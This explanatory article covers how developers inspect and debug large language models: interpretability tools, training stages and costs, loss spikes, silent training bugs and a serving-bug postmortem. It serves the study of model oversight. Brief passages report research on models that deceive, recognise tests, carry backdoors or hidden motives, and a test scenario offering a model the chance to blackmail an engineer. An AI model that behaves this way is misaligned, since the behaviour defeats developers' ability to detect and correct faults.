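# How AI developers inspect, debug and correct the large models they train

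## What does a developer have in hand when a model has been trained?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, a long sequence of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The organisation that builds the model, its developer, writes a training procedure and runs it over an enormous collection of text. The procedure automatically changes the weights a little at a time until the network predicts that text well. Further training turns the network into an assistant that answers questions or writes code.

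Developers design the training process, not the abilities it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that the network has learned. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies its Claude models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". So when a model misbehaves, its developer has to investigate mechanisms that it did not design, though it has plenty of material to work with.

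### From a sentence to the next word

When a user types "The capital of France is", software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network then replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table that it learned in training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released together with everything that went into making them. Each token's list has 4,096 numbers in the Olmo 3 version with 7 billion weights and 5,120 in the version with 32 billion.

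Each list then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smaller Olmo 3 and 64 in the larger. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward part. Attention adds some of the content of earlier tokens' lists to the current token's list, which is how "France" can affect what follows "is". The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of this part as a kind of memory, in which each unit, called a neuron, adds its own stored list when some pattern is present in the token's list.

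Both parts add to the list and neither overwrites it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole update in one line. With *h* for the running list of one token, and *a* and *f* for what attention and the feed-forward part contribute at layer *l*:

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *f*ₗ

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running list, or vector, the residual stream and think of it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, but the stream itself does no processing. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

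After the last layer, the network multiplies the running vector by one more table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software picks a token (perhaps "Paris"), appends it to the text, and runs the computation again to get the next token.

Since the final vector is a sum, the score for "Paris" is also a sum (setting aside a rescaling step), so a developer can calculate how much each part of each layer contributed to it directly. A part that contributes nothing directly may still be indispensable because a later layer depends on its output.

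The weights stay fixed while people use the model. The activations are the lists of numbers that the network computes as it runs, one list per token per layer, and they are computed afresh for each prompt. In the larger Olmo 3, the running vector alone has 5,120 numbers at each of 64 layers, or about 328,000 per token, so a prompt of a thousand tokens produces over 300 million. A developer can record all of them, but they come without labels.

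### What each stage of training leaves behind

Olmo 3 makes a good worked example because its records are public; most commercial developers keep the equivalent material to themselves.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The network reads a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and incurs a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is the loss. For each weight, the training procedure computes a gradient, which is how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The larger Olmo 3 was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, at about 8 million per step, over some 650,000 steps. Afterwards, the developer has the training text, a log of the loss and the overall size of the gradient through the run, and checkpoints,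 which are copies of the weights from particular moments in training. For the text, Ai2 started with 252.6 billion web documents and had a pool of 9.7 billion after filtering and removing duplicates.

Ai2 then continued training on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and after that on long documents. For the larger model, it ran the mathematics-and-code stage twice, with the data in a different order each time. It then averaged the two sets of weights, so the model it carried forward is not the end point of any single run.

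Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example prompts paired with the desired responses. The larger Olmo 3 had about 2.25 million of these examples. Other models had written many of the responses, and before training Ai2 removed those in which the assistant identified itself as a model other than Olmo. A developer can catch a small fault like this by reading the data, before there is any model to inspect. Preference tuning followed, using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one to make more likely and one to make less likely.

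In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore produces much of its own training material during training. A developer that stores everything has the prompts, the answers, each answer's reward score and the scoring rules.

Developers also have test results from every stage. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the larger Olmo 3 scored 66.2 after SFT, 70.7 after preference tuning and 72.5 after RL. Ai2 later extended the same RL run from 750 steps to 2,300, and the score rose to 78.1. On AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, the scores at the same four points were 69.1, 78.6, 74.2 and 69.1, so RL eventually erased the entire gain from preference tuning. Ettinger and colleagues note the drop. The scores show the stage at which it happened, but not which examples were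 responsible or what changed in the weights.

Developers can narrow down when a fault arose by running the same test on a series of checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) presents five small models with 1,707 checkpoints in total, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. Researchers can also use these to see when an ability emerges, to resume a run from the middle, or to compare two training methods from the same starting point.

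### A fault that nobody wrote

When ordinary software misbehaves, an engineer can usually reproduce the failure, step through the program until a wrong value appears, find the line responsible, and rewrite it to do what it was meant to do. Language models run on code too, and that code has bugs, both in training and in the software that serves the model to users. But a model can also learn a fault that comes from the values of its weights. The code then multiplies and adds correctly and the model still behaves wrongly, so an engineer can't fix the fault by correcting a line of code.

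An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a tool that translates activations into words helped researchers find training examples that had caused this.

The data is the closest thing to source code in this process. In *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (2026), Ai2 quotes the interpretability company Goodfire as saying, "A preference dataset is effectively 'programming' the model". Goodfire's researchers add that nobody can simply read the resulting instructions and debug them. A person can read any single pair of responses, but the instructions come from the combined effect of hundreds of thousands of pairs.

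A developer could instead start from the weights. Elhage and colleagues compare this to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program, the string of machine instructions that a computer executes. The comparison probably understates the difficulty, because a compiled program once had source code, with functions that somebody had named and separated for a reason, and the weights never did. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a network's neurons and layers do not naturally correspond to separate jobs. A developer who finds weights involved in a fault should therefore expect them to be involved in other behavior too.

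### What the developer can see and the user cannot

An outside user of a commercial model can only type prompts and read the replies. The developer can examine much more, and different items help answer different questions.

| What the developer holds | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Outputs (the user has these too) | Does the behaviour occur, and on which prompts? |
| Activations | What information is present inside the model as it handles this prompt? |
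| Weights | Which parts differ between two versions, and what happens if one part changes? |
| Gradients | Which small change to the weights or the input would alter this output most? |
| Checkpoints | When in training did the behaviour appear? |
| Training data | Were there examples of the behaviour, and how many? |
| Training logs | Did the run itself go wrong, and at which step? |
| Reward scores | Did training favour the behaviour? |
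| Test results by stage | Which stage strengthened or weakened it? |

Investigations tend to need items from several rows at once. To trace a safety regression in Olmo to individual training examples, Goodfire needed the preference data, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations as well as the finished model, according to Ai2. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, said his team could change one component and measure the result against the official checkpoints, so they did not have to guess which part of the pipeline had contributed to an effect.

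Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, and white-box methods also use weights or activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds grey-box access, which gives a limited view of the internals, and outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation and internal test results. A developer has all four kinds of access, while the external auditors discussed in the paper mostly had black-box access to the leading models at the time.

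They argue against relying on black-box tests alone because there are far too many possible inputs to cover. Testers have to guess which prompts are relevant, and the tests can miss failures that ordinary test sets do not provoke, such as a backdoor (a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off). A model may also pass a simple test for discrimination even though the reasoning behind its answers is biased. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing. It argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because the evidence concerns the actual system, does not depend on any theory of its internals, and reflects how the system would behave in practice.

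These positions conflict less than they seem to. Testing a model on a thousand prompts can show that it does something, but it can't show why, or rule out a behaviour that hasn't appeared yet. The point about faithfulness is a good one, and white-box methods have no equivalent advantage, because a reading of the model's internals can be wrong. But the point holds only if the model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test.

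### Changing the inside: ablation and steering

Recording activations only lets a developer observe the model. To find out whether an internal part affects the output, the developer has to change that part and run the model again.

In ablation, researchers remove one part, or replace it with its average over many inputs, to see how the output changes. In an example from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line ended in "rabbit". Researchers found a pattern that stood for "rabbit" in the activations before the model had begun the second line. (Finding such patterns requires other tools, such as sparse autoencoders and linear probes.) When they subtracted the pattern, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They had set out to show that the model did not plan its rhymes, and this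 result helped change their minds.

Steering instead adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. When the researchers added the pattern for "green" at the same point in the poem, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Researchers can also combine the two operations. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, but it answered "Sacramento" when the researchers swapped the patterns for Texas with those for California. If the model had memorised the answer to that one question as a whole, the swap should have made no difference.

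Such experiments are better evidence than observation, but Ferrando and colleagues describe two ways they can mislead. Setting a part to zero can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so that the damage reflects the unusual state rather than the part's role. Later parts also sometimes compensate for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair, and this makes an important part look dispensable. Coverage is also limited. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts.

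### Inspecting, explaining and correcting

Ai2 writes that developers debugging a model need to find out what changed, which training examples caused the change, and whether they can correct it without undoing improvements elsewhere. Success at one of these three tasks does not guarantee success at the others.

Inspecting means finding out what is happening. For the model that answered English questions in the wrong language, an inspection might find the point in a reply at which the activations begin to represent another language. Explaining means finding out why, which includes both the mechanism inside the network and the history that produced it. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for explaining the mechanism, and a plausible story about a single reply falls well short of it. They define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms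 to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

Correcting means changing the behaviour without doing harm elsewhere, so that English questions get English answers and French questions still get French ones. A developer can sometimes do this without an explanation of the behaviour, by training on more examples of the wanted behaviour and testing again. The developer will then detect harm elsewhere only if the tests cover it. The longer RL run that improved Olmo 3's mathematics also lowered its AlpacaEval score by five points, which Ai2 knows because AlpacaEval was among its tests.

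## Why is it easier to train a large model than to find out how it works?

Training depends on numerical scores like the one Ai2 got from AlpacaEval. At every step, a computer calculates the loss and adjusts the weights without anyone having to look at the result. Developers have no comparable score for how well they understand the finished model. A researcher who proposes an explanation of what part of the network does has to design a separate experiment to test it.

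The main pretraining run of the larger Olmo 3 made roughly 20 quadrillion small adjustments (32 billion weights times 650,000 steps), and no person chose any of them. Ordinary text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to write them. The loss also changes smoothly as a weight changes, so the training procedure can calculate an improvement for all the weights at once. Ai2's staff chose the data, the size of the network and the training schedule, but they never needed to know what any particular weight was for.

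### No agreed score for "understood"

A common inspection tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. A feature is a pattern in the activations that ideally stands for something a person can name, such as Portuguese text. SAEs have their own loss, which penalizes both the difference between the original and rebuilt activations and the number of features used. A computer can lower this loss automatically, but a low loss only means that a few features rebuild the activation well, and those features may still mean nothing to a person.

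In *Gemma Scope 2*, a technical report on a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write that there is "no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric" for an SAE's quality. They use several partial measures instead. One is how much worse the language model predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Another tests descriptions of the features. A language model reads some passages that activate a feature and some that don't, and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to try to pick out the passages that activate the feature from a shuffled list. A good result shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but it doesn't show how the feature affects the output.

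*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and a second model rebuilds the activation from that description. The score measures how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. In some early runs, the score rose while the descriptions became garbled. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on readable summaries. After that, as the score rose, the descriptions became more informative on questions with known answers, but they made false claims about the input text roughly as often as before, and the writing got worse.

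Even when researchers look for a feature that matches a known concept, reasonable scores can disagree. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to find features in a list of 131,072 for one of Google's Gemma 2 models. For Portuguese, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that perfectly separated Portuguese passages from the others. Adding it to the activations also made the model answer in Portuguese. But the feature was only weakly active on Portuguese text and ranked below many others, so it scored 4 on that measure, while the feature chosen by experts scored 100. The benchmark averages the three scores with equal weight, and a different weighting would change which agent did best.

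In response, some researchers have stopped trying to score understanding. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which it could measure progress. In a talk about his team's decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recommends proxy tasks, which are testable tasks on today's models that stand in for a larger safety problem. Each task provides its own score for interpretability tools, but a tool that does well on one task may do badly on another.

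### What training costs

Training a leading model costs a great deal of money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, estimate the cost of a run like this:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. They put it at 15 to 35% for pretraining, and the price at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a chip that can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per training token. Together these give rough prices for models whose developers publish their size and data:

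- A small model with 1 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion tokens, costs somewhere between $7,000 and $34,000.
- The main pretraining run of the larger Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens, costs between $1.3 million and $6 million. That is about 25 cents to a dollar per million tokens of text.

These figures leave out failed attempts, experiments and salaries. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research computing bills when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs for roughly a year's models took about $32 million (22.6%) of MiniMax's $141 million and about $27 million (12.3%) of Z.ai's $216 million. They estimate that OpenAI's final runs in 2024 took about $500 million out of $5 billion.

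The most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's estimates. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI projected runs costing more than a billion dollars by 2027. It also found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, so training takes a lot of skilled work too.

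Most of the money, then, goes on finding out what to train and how. But developers can use scores to guide that search too. A team can try two recipes on small models, compare the losses and test results, and keep the better one without knowing why it is better. So a developer that can afford the chips can improve its models without understanding how they work.

### What inspection costs

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 is a set of tools for inspecting Gemma 3 models in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, each in a pretrained and a chat version. It has SAEs at three places in every layer, and related tools called transcoders, which imitate the computation of a layer's feed-forward part. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports a total of more than 1 trillion trained weights and about 110 petabytes of stored data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).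 The ten Gemma models have about 88 billion weights in total, so the tools have more than eleven times as many weights as the models themselves.

The tools grow so large because an SAE needs one table of weights to turn an activation into features and another to turn the features back into an activation. For the larger Olmo 3, whose running vector has 5,120 numbers, an SAE with 256,000 features needs about 2.6 billion weights. One such SAE for each of the 64 layers would take 168 billion weights, five times as many as the model has. Storage also grows because each token has a running vector at every layer. At two bytes per number, these vectors fill about 650 kilobytes per token, while the token's text takes about four bytes.

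Tools that follow a feature across several layers need even more computing resources. McDougall and colleagues explain that both the number of weights and the amount of computation grow with the square of the number of layers, unless engineers find shortcuts. With their own shortcuts, computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but they still had to split the weights across many devices. They trained the tools that span every layer, called cross-layer transcoders, only for the two smallest Gemma models.

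This is still less computation than training a large model takes. For the first *Gemma Scope*, released in 2024 for smaller models, Google DeepMind used more than 20% of the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-3. By the six-operations rule, that is about 6% of the main Olmo 3 run. An NLA can take even less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the RL stage of an NLA for one layer of the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 in a day and a half on 16 chips, which would cost less than $2,000 at Denain and Wu's prices. The team warns that the same process may be too expensive for the largest models, but the cost of building the tools can't be the main reason that inspection lags behind training.

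Interpreting the results takes much more human effort. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei reports that Anthropic, the company he runs, had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. At five minutes per feature, a person would need about 1,250 working years to label them all. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be a small fraction of the total. Anthropic uses AI to write the labels, and McDougall and colleagues use it to test them.

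A list of labelled features doesn't show how they work together. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a group of parts that performs a task together. Software can now find many circuits automatically, but explaining what each part contributes "remains labor-intensive", according to Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*. Researchers typically form a hypothesis about one part, test it by intervening on that part, and start again if the hypothesis fails.

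### Reading a long transcript

NLAs produce ordinary sentences, which seems to avoid some of this work, but they write up to about 500 tokens for each activation they read. If an AI agent's work on a programming task leaves a transcript of 100,000 tokens, applying an NLA to every token at one layer would produce up to 50 million tokens, or about 37 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 2,500 hours to read them, more than a working year. That layer may also be the wrong one. In one test, an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of a model mentioned the motive that researchers had hidden in the model, while NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through did not.

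Another model can read the text, but producing it also takes a lot of compute, because the model that writes the descriptions is as large as the model being inspected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They also rule out reading every token that a model produces during a full-scale RL run, although this might be feasible with simpler tools such as SAEs.

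So researchers sample tokens from each transcript. To measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions showed that recognition. This requires at most 25,000 tokens of description per transcript. It works well for something that the model represents throughout a response, but a brief thought is easy to miss. If the relevant passage takes up 100 tokens of a 5,000-token response, a sample of 50 misses it completely about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If the response is 100,000 tokens long, the sample misses the same passage 95% of the time.

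In one of their tests, which gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected the model's suspicion less often than the model openly wrote it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this mainly to sampling. Reading more tokens might not have been enough, though, because even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

### Amodei's race

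Amodei argues that interpretability is in a race with model intelligence. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years it will be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. But he also thinks that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If he is right about both, the systems would arrive first, perhaps by three years or more. He set Anthropic the more ambitious goal of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

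Amodei considers interpretability urgent because models may deceive people. Developers can look for most faults by using a model, but a deceptive one may behave well when they check, so he thinks they need to see inside it. Even partial progress would help, in his view, because each advance lets developers diagnose more problems. He wants more researchers to join the field and companies to disclose how they test their models. He also supports limits on chip exports to China, partly because democracies with a lead of a year or two could spend some of that time on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

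AI development has not slowed to let interpretability research catch up. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (updated in November 2026) puts the growth in Anthropic's spending on computing at four times a year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on a complete account of how networks work, but now favours research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. This supports Amodei's view that developers need to look inside their models. The new plan is also compatible with his 2027 goal, because detecting a problem doesn't require a complete explanation of the network.

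### Can AI agents do the inspecting?

The obvious reply to Amodei is that more capable models can also do more of the interpreting. If they can, the progress that makes inspection urgent will also make it much easier. Goodfire expects that developers will soon be able to put computation into interpretability and get predictable results, much as they now do with training, and that agents will do much of the work. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this prediction.

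The tools may also come to need less computation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use a model's own neurons, which need no extra training, and let a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick out the relevant ones. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that networks were never as tangled as researchers thought and that agents could therefore study them directly.

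Agents do already improve on simpler automation. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, found that an agent that tests competing explanations of a feature produces better ones than a model that writes a single label and stops. The comparison with human experts is less favourable. Tan and colleagues gave ten agents 20 concepts each, and scored the features they chose against features that experts had chosen:

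| Measure | Best agent | Experts' features |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the feature responds, relative to others | 75 | 100 |
| How well it separates the concept from similar text | 93 | 99 |
| How well it steers the model's output | 31 | 58 |
| Average of the three (best single agent) | 66 | 86 |

Some of the agents' work was good. Claude Opus 5 tested a candidate feature for the concept "cat" on phrases such as "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", found that it responded to the letters, and rejected it. But when the same model tested a candidate for Portuguese on a Portuguese sentence and its English translation, the feature responded more strongly to the English, and the model submitted it anyway. Agents will probably get better at this, since their scores closely followed the models' general ability (a rank correlation of 0.80). The benchmark is easier than real debugging in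 one respect, because the agents were told which concept to look for.

Khan and colleagues tested agents on circuits, using 84 small models with 163 parts whose functions the researchers already knew. The best agent put 79% of the parts into the right one of five categories. Always guessing the most common category would have scored 44%. Its descriptions of what each part did were weaker, and no agent's descriptions scored above 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually started with sensible hypotheses but went wrong later, with incomplete tests or code that failed to run.

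It is also unclear whether interpretability agents gain much from examining a model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, gave these agents no clear advantage. An agent may learn much the same just by talking to the model.

All this is harder to fix because there is no score for understanding. In his talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan argues that automation won't advance the field unless researchers also automate the checking, and that they don't yet have good ways to evaluate the automated checkers. He has seen checkers report ablation experiments that their code didn't support. Khan and colleagues could mark their agents' answers because the small models came from short programs that specify what each part does. Even so, they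 left out two tasks based on a famous circuit, because an agent might have remembered the published explanation instead of working it out.

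## How do developers find faults in a training run or in the software that serves the model?

Engineers have an easier task when the fault lies in code, hardware or numerical settings, because they know what the software should compute. They can run the same calculation another way and compare the results. The hard part is often noticing that anything is wrong, because a faulty run can look normal for days.

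### Loss spikes

During a training run, engineers watch the loss, the size of the gradient, the number of tokens processed per second, and the temperature and memory use of the chips. They also run short tests on each new checkpoint. The most visible warning is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss when it should be falling gradually.

Marin, an open lab that publishes its training runs while they are in progress, saw many spikes in the loss when it trained a model with 32 billion weights in 2025. Some outside researchers thought the run was doomed, while others thought a spike was harmless if the loss soon returned to its earlier course. For about 70,000 steps, the loss did return after each spike. Then, after a spike that Marin's team called the "Bad Spike", it didn't settle back to its previous level.

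The team had noticed that an unusually large change to the weights came before each jump in the gradient, which usually came before a spike. So it capped the gradient at a fifth of the previous limit, then capped the weight changes, then skipped steps whose changes were far above the recent average. The spikes became milder but kept coming. Restarting with a rebuilt record of past updates kept training stable for only a few thousand steps. The team also tried a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), but the loss began to climb after a promising start.

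The Marin team eventually stopped the spikes by adding QK-Norm to the model's architecture. In attention, the network computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each earlier one, and their product sets how much content passes between the two tokens. QK-Norm first rescales queries and keys to a standard size, which keeps the products from becoming extreme. The team resumed training from the weights at step 80,000. The loss rose at first, but recovered within about 10 billion tokens and stopped spiking. Marin had originally left QK-Norm out because an 8-billion-weight model and a trial run at 70 billion had both trained smoothly without it. The team has not fully explained the fault and still thinks that better settings might have made QK-Norm unnecessary.

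Simpler responses can work if they suit the cause. *Foundation Model Engineering*, an online textbook, says developers of early large models would pause training, go back a few hundred steps, skip the offending batch of data, and restart. Skipping data makes sense when the data caused the problem. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), engineers traced two early spikes to sequences such as a single token repeated from beginning to end. Restarting alone is less dependable. According to *K2 Spike 2*, a model card from the open project LLM360, a restart cleared one spike, but another began 26 checkpoints later. Lowering the learning rate, which makes each step smaller, prevented spikes in the chemistry models of *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), but it also slowed training and left the final loss higher.

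Some recent runs have been much smoother. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports one isolated spike in a whole run. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that gradient spikes became more frequent as Olmo 3 trained but stayed at a low, steady rate in a model with a different architecture. Developers probably advertise smooth runs more readily than rough ones, so these reports don't show that spikes have become rare in general.

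### A silent fault, step by step

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens using 384 chips. Training speed collapsed within hours because the storage system kept removing data that the run still needed. After the team moved the data, the speed still dropped at intervals. The same drops occurred on every machine the engineers tested alone, which ruled out a faulty machine and led them to the program that loaded the data.

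After the team replaced that program and shuffled the data properly, the loss fell smoothly for two days and the logs showed nothing unusual. But at about 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 scored lower on tests than SmolLM2, an older model with 1.7 billion weights, had at the same point in its training. SmolLM3 should have scored higher, because it was nearly twice as large and was trained on better data.

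The team had already tested every change to the architecture and data in smaller experiments, which left only a few differences in the training software. The most obvious was tensor parallelism, which splits each table of weights across several chips. SmolLM3 needed two chips, while SmolLM2 had fitted on one. The engineers therefore trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with SmolLM3's recipe twice, with and without the split. The split version had a higher loss and lower test scores, so the fault had to be in the splitting.

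Training starts from random weights, and each chip generates its own share. The code gave both chips the same seed, the number that determines a random sequence, so the two shares were correlated when they should have been independent. The team fixed this by adding each chip's number to the seed. It repeated the comparison, confirmed that the split and unsplit versions now matched, and restarted SmolLM3 from the beginning. Finding the bug took less than a day once the low scores had appeared. The two days of discarded training had used about 18,000 chip-hours, worth $28,000 to $55,000 at Denain and Wu's prices.

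The earlier experiments at 3 billion weights had used the same split without exposing the bug, probably because every version being compared had it. Hugging Face caught the bug only because it had kept intermediate checkpoints from SmolLM2, a similar older model whose scores gave the team an idea of what to expect.

### Comparing each part with a correct version

Amazon looks for such faults before a long run starts. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system that compares each part of the training software with a trusted result from elsewhere, such as the model's original code or an exact calculation. In September and October 2026 it found 61 problems across three training frameworks (shared software for running the training) and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, including the following:

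- The software for GLM-5.3-Flash left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model got no training in when to stop.
- When one framework loaded gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of a weight table in each of the model's 32 experts, which are sub-networks that handle different tokens. The tables were square, so no size check failed. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell.
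- One setting stored the weights as 16-bit numbers, which have too few digits to register very small changes. In a sample of weights that a training step should have changed, 92% kept their old values, and the loss looked normal.

Some of the comparisons require an exact match. Gradients vary slightly with rounding, so for them the system calculates a relative error, where *g* is the gradient from the training software and *r* is the gradient from the trusted code:

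*s* = ‖*g* − *r*‖ ÷ ‖*r*‖

A part fails if *s* is more than four times the error that noise alone produces. In runs with no known defect, the highest *s* was 3.44 times that error, and the lowest *s* for a defect the check caught was 4.35 times. The margin is narrow, and a defect with a smaller effect would pass.

Checks on individual parts were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. Tests of whole runs were the first to find 21 problems, only one of which was silent. *TTrace* (2025), which also checks distributed training for errors, found three new silent bugs in stable releases of NVIDIA's widely used training software, and NVIDIA confirmed all three.

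### Chips that stop and chips that miscalculate

When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which cites Meta's 2024 paper. Automatic recovery still kept the run training more than 90% of the time.

Larger runs fail more often. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that Meta would see a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips. If all the chips had to restart together, recovery would take 10 of those 18 minutes, leaving 44% of the time for training. Meta divides the chips into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so that only the group with the failed chip has to restart. This raises the share of time spent training to 80%.

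Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong numbers without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened once every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta blamed silent corruption for six of the Llama 3 interruptions. In a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips, numerical errors and silent corruption accounted for 37 of 678 interruptions, and engineers traced all 37 to seven machines. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million, and engineers identified the machine that held them.

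Meta now also looks for faulty machines by running the same short training job on each one, with settings that make the result repeatable. A machine may be faulty if its checkpoint differs from the others.

Other researchers want to catch errors during the run. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) detect suspicious weight changes and recompute the latest step. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that errors in calculating queries and keys did lasting damage, and their method of protecting training added 1.65 to 6.76% to the running time. Neither team tested a model with more than about 1.3 billion weights, so it isn't clear how well these methods would work in the largest runs.

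### Good weights, faulty service

A model can come out of training in good order and still give bad answers because of the software that runs it for users. In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that these complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation in late August and found three overlapping bugs:

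- A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers.
- A wrong setting sometimes gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens, so an answer in English could contain Thai or Chinese characters.
- A bug in a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, broke a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The best token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates.

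The compiler bug was especially hard to isolate because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and whether debugging tools were on. An older workaround had hidden it until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. They eventually isolated a small piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on Google's AI chips. Anthropic then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

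Anthropic's tests had missed these bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its scores barely changed. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Each bug affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to one cause.

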